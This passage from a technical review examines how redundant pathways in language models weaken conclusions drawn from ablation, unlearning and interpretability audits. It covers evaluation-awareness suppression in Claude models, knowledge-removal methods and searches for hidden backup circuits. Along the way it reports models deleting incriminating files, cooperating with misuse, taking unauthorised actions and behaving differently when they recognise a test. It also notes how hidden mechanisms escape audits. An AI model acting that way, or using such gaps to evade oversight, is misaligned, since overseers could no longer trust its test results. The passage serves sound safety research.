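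| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search averages each edge's importance over all the prompts, so it returns one circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism. The mixed circuit in the bottom row is therefore not evidence that the model does both tasks with one mechanism. Most of its edges came from only one task's circuit (15% from addition and 55% from entity binding), and another 28% were in both.

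Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

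A one-way transfer is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because one circuit may include everything the other needs. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all involving IOI or entity binding, are more convincing. However, the researchers estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the search on new prompts. Since repeated searches can give quite different circuits, some of these failures to transfer might disappear if several runs were combined.

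They also tried to find such divisions without labels, by grouping prompts on which similar edges were important. The grouping separated the two versions in all seven of these pairs. In the other pairs, the circuits it produced were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts. The method may detect large differences in mechanism, but it isn't yet reliable for smaller ones.

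Comparing the circuits' parts doesn't resolve the matter either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that two search methods found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23% on average. When EAP-IG found the circuits for two different tasks, they overlapped by 56%. In this comparison, the method affected the circuit more than the task did.

The level of detail matters just as much. With EAP-IG, heads and MLP layers that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 4% for individual neurons. The model may still use the same mechanism for prompts whose circuits share few neurons. In the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic, two sums can activate different neurons even though the model solves both by adding up partial constraints.

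Identical outputs can also have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied Pythia models that get stuck repeating a phrase. In one condition, the repetition began naturally after ordinary text. In the other, the researchers placed the phrase in the prompt twice to give the model a pattern to copy. They matched the prompts so that both conditions produced the same repeated words.

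Pythia-1.4B's predictions were confident from the first natural repetition, but became confident only gradually when copying. Two attention heads promoted continuing the loop in both conditions. A third did so strongly only in natural repetition, and a fourth only in copying. The two shared heads became most active after a couple of natural repetitions, which suggests that the loop may start through one mechanism and then also trigger the copying mechanism.

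These head scores come from translating each head's output into words, so they show which words a head promotes but not whether the model's behaviour depends on that head. The text before the loop also differed between conditions, and some heads may have responded to that difference. The study gives good reasons to suspect two mechanisms, but disabling the condition-specific heads would be a better test.

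### Criteria for counting mechanisms

A model might use two mechanisms on the same input, or one mechanism on some inputs and another on the rest. Only the second criterion below is specific to the case where the mechanism varies by input.

1. The circuits should differ more than circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of input.
2. If the mechanisms handle different inputs, each circuit should fail on the other's inputs in an edge-level test.
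3. Researchers should be able to disable either mechanism in the intact model while the other continues to make its contribution. They should use replacement values that the model could produce itself.
4. The mechanisms should differ in more than their edges, for example by using different intermediate results or by failing on different inputs.

The third criterion excludes circuits that work only when the rest of the model is switched off. It doesn't require either mechanism to be sufficient on its own, since additive mechanisms often aren't. Two exact copies of a circuit would meet this criterion but not the fourth. Whether to count them as two mechanisms depends on the purpose, since removing the behaviour requires finding both copies but predicting its errors requires studying only one.

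| Case | Differs more than repeated searches | Fails on the other's inputs | Separately disabled | Differs in more than edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and memorised table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two IOI circuits with 4.1% overlap | Only with the overlap penalty | Not applicable | No | Not established |
| Rare and common words | Slightly | Mostly no | Not established | Only in timing |
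| Seven pairs of task versions | Not established | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| Natural and copied repetition | Not established | Not established | Not established | In confidence |

Only the networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to have two mechanisms meet all four criteria. The IOI circuits fail the criterion that matters most for mechanisms that run on the same input, so "two descriptions" currently fits them better than "two mechanisms". In the third row, the model does settle on its answer in later layers when the words are rare, but the transfer results suggest that it uses much the same computation and takes longer to finish.

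Some of the earlier cases do better than the IOI circuits. Clock and Pizza meet the fourth criterion because a Pizza circle fails on pairs of numbers that a Clock circle handles, but the clearest examples were in separate networks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing one lookup feature changed only the last digit of a predicted year. This meets half of the third criterion, which also requires changing the approximate size and checking that the last digit stays the same.

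## When an ablation result supports a safety claim

A developer who disables part of a model might conclude that the model doesn't rely on that part, that the part produces some behaviour, or that the model has lost an ability. Each conclusion depends on an assumption beyond the ablation result, and redundancy can make that assumption false.

### Three inferences from removing a part

Suppose researchers remove a component, or a group of components, called X. The argument that the model doesn't rely on X goes like this:

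1. Removing X left the behaviour unchanged.
2. If the model relied on X, removing X would have changed the behaviour.
3. So the model doesn't rely on X.

Premise 2 fails if another component could already produce the behaviour by itself, or takes over when X is removed. It also fails if the measure is too coarse, since accuracy can stay the same when X is removed even if X was contributing.

To support a safety claim with an ablation result, researchers need a continuous measure of the behaviour and a test of the parts that could substitute for the ablated one. They can reveal a dormant backup by holding it at its value from the intact run, so that it can't compensate for the ablation. If the substitute was already active in the intact run, researchers have to remove both parts together.

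The argument that X is the mechanism has a different weak point:

1. Removing X ended the behaviour.
2. Removing something other than the mechanism would not have ended it.
3. So X is the mechanism.

Premise 2 is false in many ordinary cases. X may be only half of the mechanism, as each of the two circuits is in the toy model that checks divisibility by 6. X may supply information that several mechanisms use, as the Dallas features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing X may also just damage the model.

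Researchers can rule out general damage by showing that the model keeps its other abilities and that equally large changes elsewhere don't end the behaviour. Restoring X alone in a corrupted run shows whether X is sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers still have to show what X computes, because a late component that only carries the finished answer would pass all these tests.

The argument that the model has lost an ability claims the most:

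1. Removing X ended the behaviour in the tests.
2. If the model could still produce the behaviour, the tests would have shown it.
3. So the model can no longer produce it.

Premise 2 fails here if the model uses another route on inputs outside the tests, or if a surviving route is currently too weak to determine the output but could do so with a helpful prompt or a little more training. Trying to bring the behaviour back is therefore more informative than repeating the original tests. These attempts should cover unfamiliar inputs and include some further training. Failing to recover the behaviour makes the conclusion more likely but doesn't prove it.

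### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Safety tests are a good guide to a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this. If a model behaves well only because of this recognition, it will behave worse in ordinary use than its test results suggest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, reports an attempt to measure the effect. Researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activity that seemed related to being tested, and pushed the activity the opposite way at every token. Ten were learned features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrast vectors, made by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another. For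 example, one prompt described the Assistant as undergoing testing, and the other as having a conversation with a user.

The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which Sonnet 4.5 could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. For most directions, the misbehaviour rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

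Using only contrast vectors, Anthropic ran similar experiments on two later models, Claude Opus 4.6, a production model (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), and Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Both experiments included automated audits, in which another AI model tests the target in a range of situations and a grader scores its behaviour.

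| Model | Suppressed, one at a time | Controls | Change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 features, 4 contrast vectors | 10 random features | From 0% to at most 8–9% in the main test; 0% with the controls |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 contrast vectors | Contrast vectors from unrelated sentences | Moderate rise in audits with one vector; much smaller changes with the others and the controls |
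| Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 contrast vectors | Contrast vectors from unrelated sentences | Moderate rise in audits with all three; smaller or no clear changes with the controls |

One of the unrelated pairs matched a sentence about a train arriving at a station with one about it leaving. Such controls matter because any strong enough push might make a model misbehave. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the random features had the same strength as the ten chosen features, but the four contrast vectors varied in strength, so the controls match those four less exactly.

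### What the increases support

The increases are good evidence that something in the suppressed directions helps prevent misbehaviour, but they don't show that evaluation awareness is the mechanism behind the good behaviour. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in at least 91% of the scenarios.

They also don't establish that the relevant part is awareness. Anthropic thinks a direction is unlikely to mix awareness with ethical behaviour, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files after the suppression, without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies its misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the intervention may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

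In the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, cooperation with people trying to misuse the model increased the most. Anthropic points out that wondering whether a situation is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. If so, this suspicion would also protect the model in real use, and suppressing it would exaggerate the gap between tests and deployment.

An experiment without suppression gives better evidence of how the features relate to normal behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, ten for each scenario, and measured how active four of the features were. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, this activity predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to be related to behaviour at their natural strength, whereas Che and Li's work raises doubts about whether this is true in many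 steering experiments. But the correlation was weak and can't show that the features caused the difference in behaviour.

### Why a small change is weaker evidence

On some tests, suppression changed little or nothing. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on a test involving financial crimes, with or without suppression. On 50 prompts that offered a chance to sabotage research, its misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases. Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, although in some cases it was much less likely to mention that it was being tested.

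Anthropic takes the Sonnet 4.5 results as a sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". That may be right, but the argument is the first of the three inferences, and its second premise is doubtful here because the researchers suppressed one direction at a time. If the model represents the test in several places, the remaining representations could keep its behaviour unchanged.

Tests of Opus 4.6 provide direct evidence of this problem. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to look for unspoken awareness that the blackmail scenario was a test. Suppressing the testing-versus-conversation vector almost eliminated spoken awareness. Unspoken awareness fell substantially but remained fairly common. The near-zero rate of blackmail therefore can't show that the model would behave well without recognising the test, because the model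 often still seemed to recognise it.

The rate of unspoken awareness is uncertain. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the oracle's description of at least one token suggested a test. If the model had no awareness and the oracle wrongly detected it on 2% of tokens, with independent errors, this procedure would still count 64% of responses as aware. Applying the same procedure to ordinary conversations would show how much of the remaining awareness comes from such errors.

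An example with invented numbers shows how redundancy weakens the evidence. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model's good behaviour depends on awareness. If it doesn't, suppressing one representation of awareness produces only a small change in behaviour 95% of the time. If it does, the change is small 10% of the time when awareness has one representation and 80% of the time when it has several. The table shows the updated probability that the behaviour depends on awareness.

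| How the model might represent awareness | After a small change | After a large change |
|---|---|---|
| In one place | 10% | 95% |
| In one place or several, equally likely | 32% | 92% |

If removing awareness changes the behaviour a lot, and controls rule out general damage, the change is hard to explain unless the behaviour depends on awareness. A small change could mean either that the behaviour doesn't depend on awareness or that the experiment removed only part of that awareness. Allowing for redundancy therefore more than triples the probability, after a small change, that the behaviour depends on awareness, but barely affects the conclusion from a large change.

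Whether a model deletes a file is a yes-or-no measure, like accuracy, so it can also miss a partial effect. Suppression might make deletion much more likely relative to refusal but still leave refusal more likely, and the recorded deletion rate would stay at zero. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two actions could reveal this effect.

Awareness of being tested may also have opposite effects in different situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to find where that activity differs from what the model writes. The tool was mostly applied to responses that monitoring had flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model. In some cases, the activity appeared to represent the situation as a test, and the model behaved well without mentioning this. In others,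 it appeared to represent the environment as fake, and the model took an unauthorised action anyway. If awareness restrains a model in some scenarios and makes it careless in others, suppressing that awareness could change many individual responses but leave the average about the same.

The results for the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 also have two possible explanations. Suppressing almost any direction reduced its spoken awareness of being tested to zero, and its misbehaviour rose more than the final version's did. Anthropic concludes that training had improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness. But the representations of being tested also became more prominent during training, so the final version may have had more of them left after researchers suppressed one. Its smaller increase in misbehaviour therefore doesn't clearly support Anthropic's explanation.

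Comparisons with older models don't settle this either, because the older models were tested without suppression, and awareness may have improved their scores too. With suppression, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate in the main test stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's 11%, and the early version of Mythos Preview still scored better in the audits than Opus 4.6.

### Better tests of awareness

The obvious fix is to suppress several representations together and check that unspoken awareness is gone before measuring behaviour. This may be hard to do without disrupting the model in other ways. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the researchers were already suppressing representations about as strongly as they could without causing unusual outputs, and suppressing several at once could do more damage.

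The other approach is to use situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests. In audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, after excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. Most of this awareness was unspoken. In internal coding sessions, it appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%). These sessions usually involve lower stakes than the audits, so comparing the two rates doesn't directly measure how realistic the audits are. But the rates suggest that ordinary use can be less like a test than an audit in which the model's awareness of testing is partly suppressed.

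Finding the right representation to suppress is also difficult. The researchers built a separate detector for Mythos Preview by comparing prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that didn't. Its results correlated only weakly with those from the tool that turned activity into words. The detector may have been noisy, or the two methods may have picked up different representations. If they picked up different representations, that would be a good reason not to rely on suppressing any one direction.

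The question still applies to newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes another suppression experiment, and also reports that steering Mythos 5 against recognising that it was being graded affected how it communicated in coding tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

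The same reasoning applies to tests for hidden abilities. Researchers suppressed awareness and refusal directions in Opus 4.6 to see whether it was deliberately underperforming on two sets of biology questions. Its scores did not change significantly. Anthropic rightly says this provides no evidence of deliberate underperformance. The result is only weak evidence that the model did not underperform deliberately, because it could have done so through some other representation.

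### Why removing knowledge requires cutting every branch

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer supplies certain information but keeps its other abilities. This requires the third inference, from a successful removal to a lost ability. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the AND, OR and ADDER gates they described earlier to work out which neurons to change.

They first find one circuit for the material the model should forget and another for a task it should keep. They identify the gates in both circuits and turn them into logical formulas. For two neurons, A and B, that feed into a third, the basic rules are

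not (A AND B) = (not A) OR (not B)

not (A OR B) = (not A) AND (not B)

If an OR gate has ten branches, disabling nine leaves the ability intact, so removing the ability requires disabling all ten. An ADDER gate also requires disabling every branch, because any that remain still contribute. Keeping an ability has different requirements.

| Gate | To remove the ability | To keep the ability |
|---|---|---|
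| AND | Disable at least one branch | Keep every branch |
| OR | Disable every branch | Keep at least one branch |
| ADDER | Disable every branch | Keep every branch |

A program then searches for a way to satisfy both sets of requirements, but sometimes none exists. Suppose the harmful ability needs either neuron A or neuron B, while the useful ability needs both B and C. Removing the harmful ability requires disabling both A and B, but the useful ability would then lose B. Chen and colleagues call B a conflict neuron. They retrain neurons like A only to forget the harmful material, and conflict neurons to forget it while preserving the useful task.

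In the open model Zephyr-7B before unlearning, 32–44% of neurons were classified as conflict neurons, which are needed both for the material to forget and for the task to keep. The share varied with the material and the task. Only 4–16% of neurons were needed just for the material to forget. Ablating every mechanism behind a redundant ability is therefore likely to affect neurons that the model uses for other things.

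It also depends on finding every branch. If a search had a 90% chance of finding each of five independent branches, it would find all five only 59% of the time. CLUE's method for identifying OR gates relies on denoising, which misses dormant backups. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are fixed and don't follow changes in the important neurons during retraining. A route that becomes important after the others are gone would not be in the original formula.

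Larger circuits led to more forgetting in these experiments. This fits the earlier finding that the smallest faithful circuits keep only one edge from each OR gate, so a method that relies on them would leave the gate's other branches unchanged. The experiments don't isolate that explanation, though, because a larger circuit probably also means retraining more of the model.

### Whether the knowledge has gone

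Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on hazardous cybersecurity and biology questions, with four different choices of which task to preserve. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| Measurement in Zephyr-7B | Before | After CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on cybersecurity questions | 44.5% | 70–74% |
| Wrong answers on biology questions | 35.5% | 59–71% |
| Average accuracy on unrelated tasks | 62% | 39–50% |

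CLUE usually caused more forgetting than the other methods while preserving more of the model's other abilities. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% of them right. The model scored close to that on cybersecurity, but it still did better than guessing on biology. In one condition it answered 41% of the biology questions correctly, so these tests alone show that some of the knowledge remained.

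Performance on unrelated tasks fell enough to make even the cybersecurity result hard to interpret. A model that has become worse at many things will also answer fewer hazardous questions correctly, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage, which could be easier to reverse than the loss of specific facts.

Precise targeting seems to have helped keep abilities more than it helped remove them. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues let the second stage of retraining change every neuron instead of only the conflict neurons. Forgetting changed by half a percentage point, but accuracy on the task they wanted to keep fell by 26 points.

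The lower scores may have another explanation, because CLUE trains the model to answer the unwanted questions with rejections such as "I don't know". A model could learn this by losing the knowledge or by learning a new route that suppresses it, much like the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the knowledge is only suppressed, later training that weakens the suppression could bring it back.

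Chen and colleagues searched for the circuits again after unlearning. When the model had to forget cybersecurity material but keep its ability to do a sentiment task, conflict neurons fell from 44% to 28%, while neurons used only for the forgotten material rose from 4% to 9%. The researchers conclude that unlearning had separated the two circuits. These changes don't show whether the knowledge survived, because a circuit found after unlearning reproduces the model's new responses. The extra neurons could be part of the mechanism for rejecting questions.

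A test of whether the knowledge can return would need to distinguish recovering old facts from learning them again. Researchers could briefly retrain the model on some of the removed facts, then test it on others that don't follow from them. If the facts left out of the retraining came back, the model must have retained information about them. Researchers could give the same training to a model that never learned any of the facts, as a control. CLUE's reported measures include accuracy, text overlap, and a test for traces of the training data, but good scores on these wouldn't rule out recovery.

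Facts may be hard to remove completely. Hochman and colleagues found a second sufficient set of layers for most of the facts they tested, and an edit to a layer that appears in only one set would leave the other available.

### When redundancy protects a safety behaviour

Redundancy makes a behaviour harder to remove, which can help when developers want to keep it. Researchers first tied refusal to a single internal direction and later to several. If more than one of these directions can produce a refusal alone, the model can lose one and still refuse harmful requests.

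The results from Sonnet 4.5 are consistent with this kind of protection. Anthropic thinks the model's improved behaviour in tests probably comes from several mechanisms, some of which don't involve recognising a test. If that is right, a model could fail to recognise a test and still behave well. But the experiments didn't identify those other mechanisms, so we don't know whether any of them would be enough on its own.

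Several routes also provide less protection if they share a weak point. Three refusal mechanisms that depend on the same signal of a harmful request would all fail if that signal disappeared. To find out whether the routes are independent, researchers would have to disable the inputs to the routes as well as the routes themselves.

Redundancy can also hide the gradual weakening of a safety behaviour. Suppose a model has three mechanisms, each sufficient to make it refuse every request in a test. If further training destroys two of them, the model will still pass the test, but losing the third would now stop it from refusing. Developers could detect this change by disabling the mechanisms one at a time and in combination, before and after the training, and recording how many the model can lose before it stops refusing.

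## What an audit can certify when pathways may be hidden

An interpretability audit searches a model's internals for a mechanism of concern, such as one that conceals a goal or recognises safety tests. Auditors can show that such a mechanism exists with a single well-tested example, however many other mechanisms the model has. A claim that there are no others also covers everything they didn't find, so one hidden backup makes it false. Redundancy therefore weakens only the second claim, although it can make a real mechanism look unimportant if auditors test it by ablation alone.

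The value of a clean result depends on how often the search would find a hidden mechanism if the model had one. Suppose auditors start with a 20% chance that it does, and the search never raises false alarms. If the search finds 90% of such mechanisms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it finds 30%, the chance only falls to 15%. Searches tend to do best on mechanisms that are active and have no substitute, so a hit rate measured on those will overstate how often the search finds the rest.

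### Searching combinations, and searching repeatedly

The most direct way to expose a substitute is joint ablation, which removes several components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. On the paper's prompts, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three name-mover heads lowered it by only 0.28, and removing the eight known backup heads lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone (0.67).

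Gong and colleagues already knew which eleven heads to remove. GPT-2 small has about nine quadrillion possible groups of eleven heads, and in larger models even testing all the small groups can take a long time. The times below are extrapolated from the three minutes Gong and colleagues needed to ablate each head of Llama-3.1-8B once, using 48 prompts and one GPU.

| Heads removed together | Groups in GPT-2 small | Groups in Llama-3.1-8B | Time for Llama-3.1-8B |
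|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 178 million | 1 year |
| 4 | 17 million | 46 billion | 250 years |

Without the eleven heads, GPT-2 small still had a logit difference of 1.27 and preferred the right name on 71% of prompts. Other parts of the model must therefore do some of this task, even though its circuit is probably the most closely studied in any language model.

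Combining noising with denoising takes much less computation, since it only doubles the number of searches, from one to two. It finds redundant routes that are already active but misses dormant backups.

Auditors can also repeat the same search on different prompts, though each repeat requires another full search. Runs of the same method aren't independent, because a method that gives a dormant backup a score near zero will probably do so every time. If the runs were independent and each had a 60% chance of catching a particular route, all three of three runs would miss it only about 6% of the time, so the real chance of missing a dormant backup is probably higher. Agreement between runs is good evidence that the circuit they found isn't an accident of the prompts, but it does little to rule out other routes.

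### Removing the first circuit and looking for another

A rediscovery test deals with part of this problem. Auditors find a circuit, delete its edges from the graph, and run the same search on what remains. The test takes about as long as the original search, plus the time needed to check the new circuits.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used this test in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* to study how models distinguish people from things. After "The victim was examined by the", the next word would naturally name a person. After "The victim was blinded by the", it is more likely to name a thing. They measured the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things, in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

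The smallest circuit that EAP-IG found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 contained 1.7% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Three runs with different prompts gave circuits that overlapped by at least 80%. Ablating just the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model, while ablating any other group of 20 tested left it at 0.58 or more.

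They then deleted the whole circuit and searched again. The best replacement in any of the four models had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they deleted only the top 20 edges, the best replacements had a faithfulness between 0.02 and 0.06.

This negative result is strong evidence that the remaining edges contain no second compact circuit that EAP-IG could find and that would do this task on these prompts. Punzo and colleagues say it doesn't rule out a backup that needs a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

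The second search also added less than it might seem to. The table compares the faithfulness of the whole model without the top 20 edges to that of the best circuit found among the remaining edges.

| Model | Everything that remained | Best rediscovered circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

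If the components that remain after the ablation can't do the task together, a subset of them is unlikely to do much better, though it could do slightly better if the search left out components that oppose the answer. The ablation had therefore already made a strong replacement unlikely. Rediscovery should be more informative when the behaviour survives the first removal.

The result could also mean that the experiment found an entry point shared by several mechanisms rather than a single mechanism. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-scoring connections carries the input into the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If several later mechanisms depend on that layer, cutting its input would disable them all. Auditors could check by leaving the early connections in place, deleting only the later part of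 the circuit, and searching again.

The type of ablation may matter too, because a backup mechanism that responds to a missing signal might not respond to an opposite one. Punzo and colleagues replaced the signal on each ablated edge with the signal from the other prompt, so the model received opposing evidence instead of none.

The models do seem to handle animacy in other ways on other prompts. When Punzo and colleagues took sentences from a different dataset and also changed the possible answers to names, the full models were still right 84–94% of the time, but the original circuits were right only 5–52% of the time. A finding of "no replacement" therefore applies only to the prompts tested, and auditors should state that limit.

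### Conditional co-ablation

The IOI task suits this kind of search better because most of the behaviour survives the first removal. Gong and colleagues' method starts with a known first pathway, S (here, the three name movers), and then looks for components that matter more once S is removed.

1. Ablate every other head in turn while S is in place, and record how much the logits change.
2. Ablate S and treat the damaged model as the new baseline.
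3. Ablate every other head in turn again, and record the changes from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of each head's first effect from the size of its second.

For a head u, the score is

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u without S) − E(effect of ablating u with S)

E measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each word by its original probability and averaging over the prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as zero effect because it doesn't alter the probabilities. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

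If only two words matter, E is proportional to the square of the change in the logit difference. The invented numbers below are based on that square and include the backup and the eraser compared earlier.

| Component | Effect with S | Effect without S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 2.8 | 7.84 |
| Eraser that stops when S is gone | −2.8 | 0 | −7.84 |
| Independent contributor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
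| Irrelevant component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier test for redundancy gave the backup and the eraser the same value, because each one's effect on the right answer rises by 2.8 when S is removed. Squaring the effect removes its direction, which puts the two components at opposite ends of the ranking. In practice, when Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by the change in each head's direct contribution to the right name, the top eight repeatedly included a negative name mover.

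It would be simpler to look for backups in the intact model, but Gong and colleagues prove that this can be impossible. Their proof uses a small constructed model:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a push towards the right answer, b is the activity of a backup, and q is 1 when S is in place and 0 when it is gone. Another component, n, is exactly as active as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula.

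While S is in place, the formula multiplies b by zero, so ablating b changes nothing and its gradient is zero. The same is true of n. Any score based only on a component's own activity, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give b and n the same value. Once S is removed, b supplies the whole push towards the answer, while n still does nothing.

This shows that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component, but not that such cases are common. The proof also covers only information about one component at a time. An auditor could still find b by comparing its activity with that of other components or by examining its weights.

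A second proof shows why the method needs little compute. If S were a single component, the change in u's effect would be their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. With three components in S, the change is the sum of all seven interactions between u and combinations of them (three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way). The method measures that sum without testing each combination, so it needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B it took six minutes. But interactions can cancel in the sum, so a component that interacts strongly with parts of S could still get a low score.

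### How well it finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation ranked the eight known backup heads above the other heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking would score 0.5. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.941.

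That is a large improvement, but an auditor who examined only the method's top eight heads would have missed four of the eight known backups, and one who examined the top twenty would have missed about two.

The backups were also detectable in the intact model, where ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave a score of 0.93. These backups are therefore not as well hidden as the one in the proof. Gong and colleagues also applied a gradient method before and after the removal, and the difference between the two results scored 0.938. This suggests that comparing results before and after the removal matters more than the particular measure of effect size.

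The heads the method selected do seem to contribute to the repair. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the top eight selected heads at their values from the intact run so that they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups instead. Some of the selected heads may be undocumented backups, or holding them fixed may have caused other damage.

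Adding the eight heads also made the name-mover circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues measured how much the logit difference dropped when they removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit. The two drops differed by 0.47 for the original circuit, 0.24 with the eight heads added, and 0.50 with random heads added instead.

This improvement applies to only one removal, but completeness requires a small gap for every subset of the circuit. A small gap also doesn't show that the search found the right heads. A simpler ranking, based only on how much each head mattered after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18, although only one of its top eight heads was a known backup.

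The main limit is that auditors must already know part of a first pathway. Starting from one name mover worked as well as starting from three, but starting from the wrong heads did worse than chance. Gong and colleagues found 16 other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and using these as S gave an average score of 0.40. If a model has two complete pathways that are both active, the auditor may have no starting point.

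The evidence outside IOI is weaker. Across twelve tests involving four kinds of attention head, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head carried. In eight other open models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing S and the selected heads always did more damage than removing S and random heads. But in three of the eight, removing S and heads chosen by one-at-a-time ablation did even more damage.

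### Reading the activations of a production model

In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that auditors can apply without having found a first pathway or even suspecting what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which starts as two copies of the audited model. One copy receives an activation from a single layer at a single token and describes it in words. The other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and the finished tools recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

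This training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not lower that rate. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore recommend using the tool to suggest hypotheses and using other methods to check them.

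The Opus 4.6 audit shows that this can work. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the auditors to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

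In another case, two pathways competed. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both the earlier answer and the tool's result influenced the reply, the earlier answer more strongly. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the wrongly reported answer and not before it, so the auditors doubted that the model had planned to deceive.

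Both cases support the claim "we found one", because independent evidence confirmed what the descriptions suggested. The tool's results on evaluation awareness show why the claim "there is no other" is harder to support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a response as aware if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware by this measure on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. As a control, they applied the same procedure to 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged only two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

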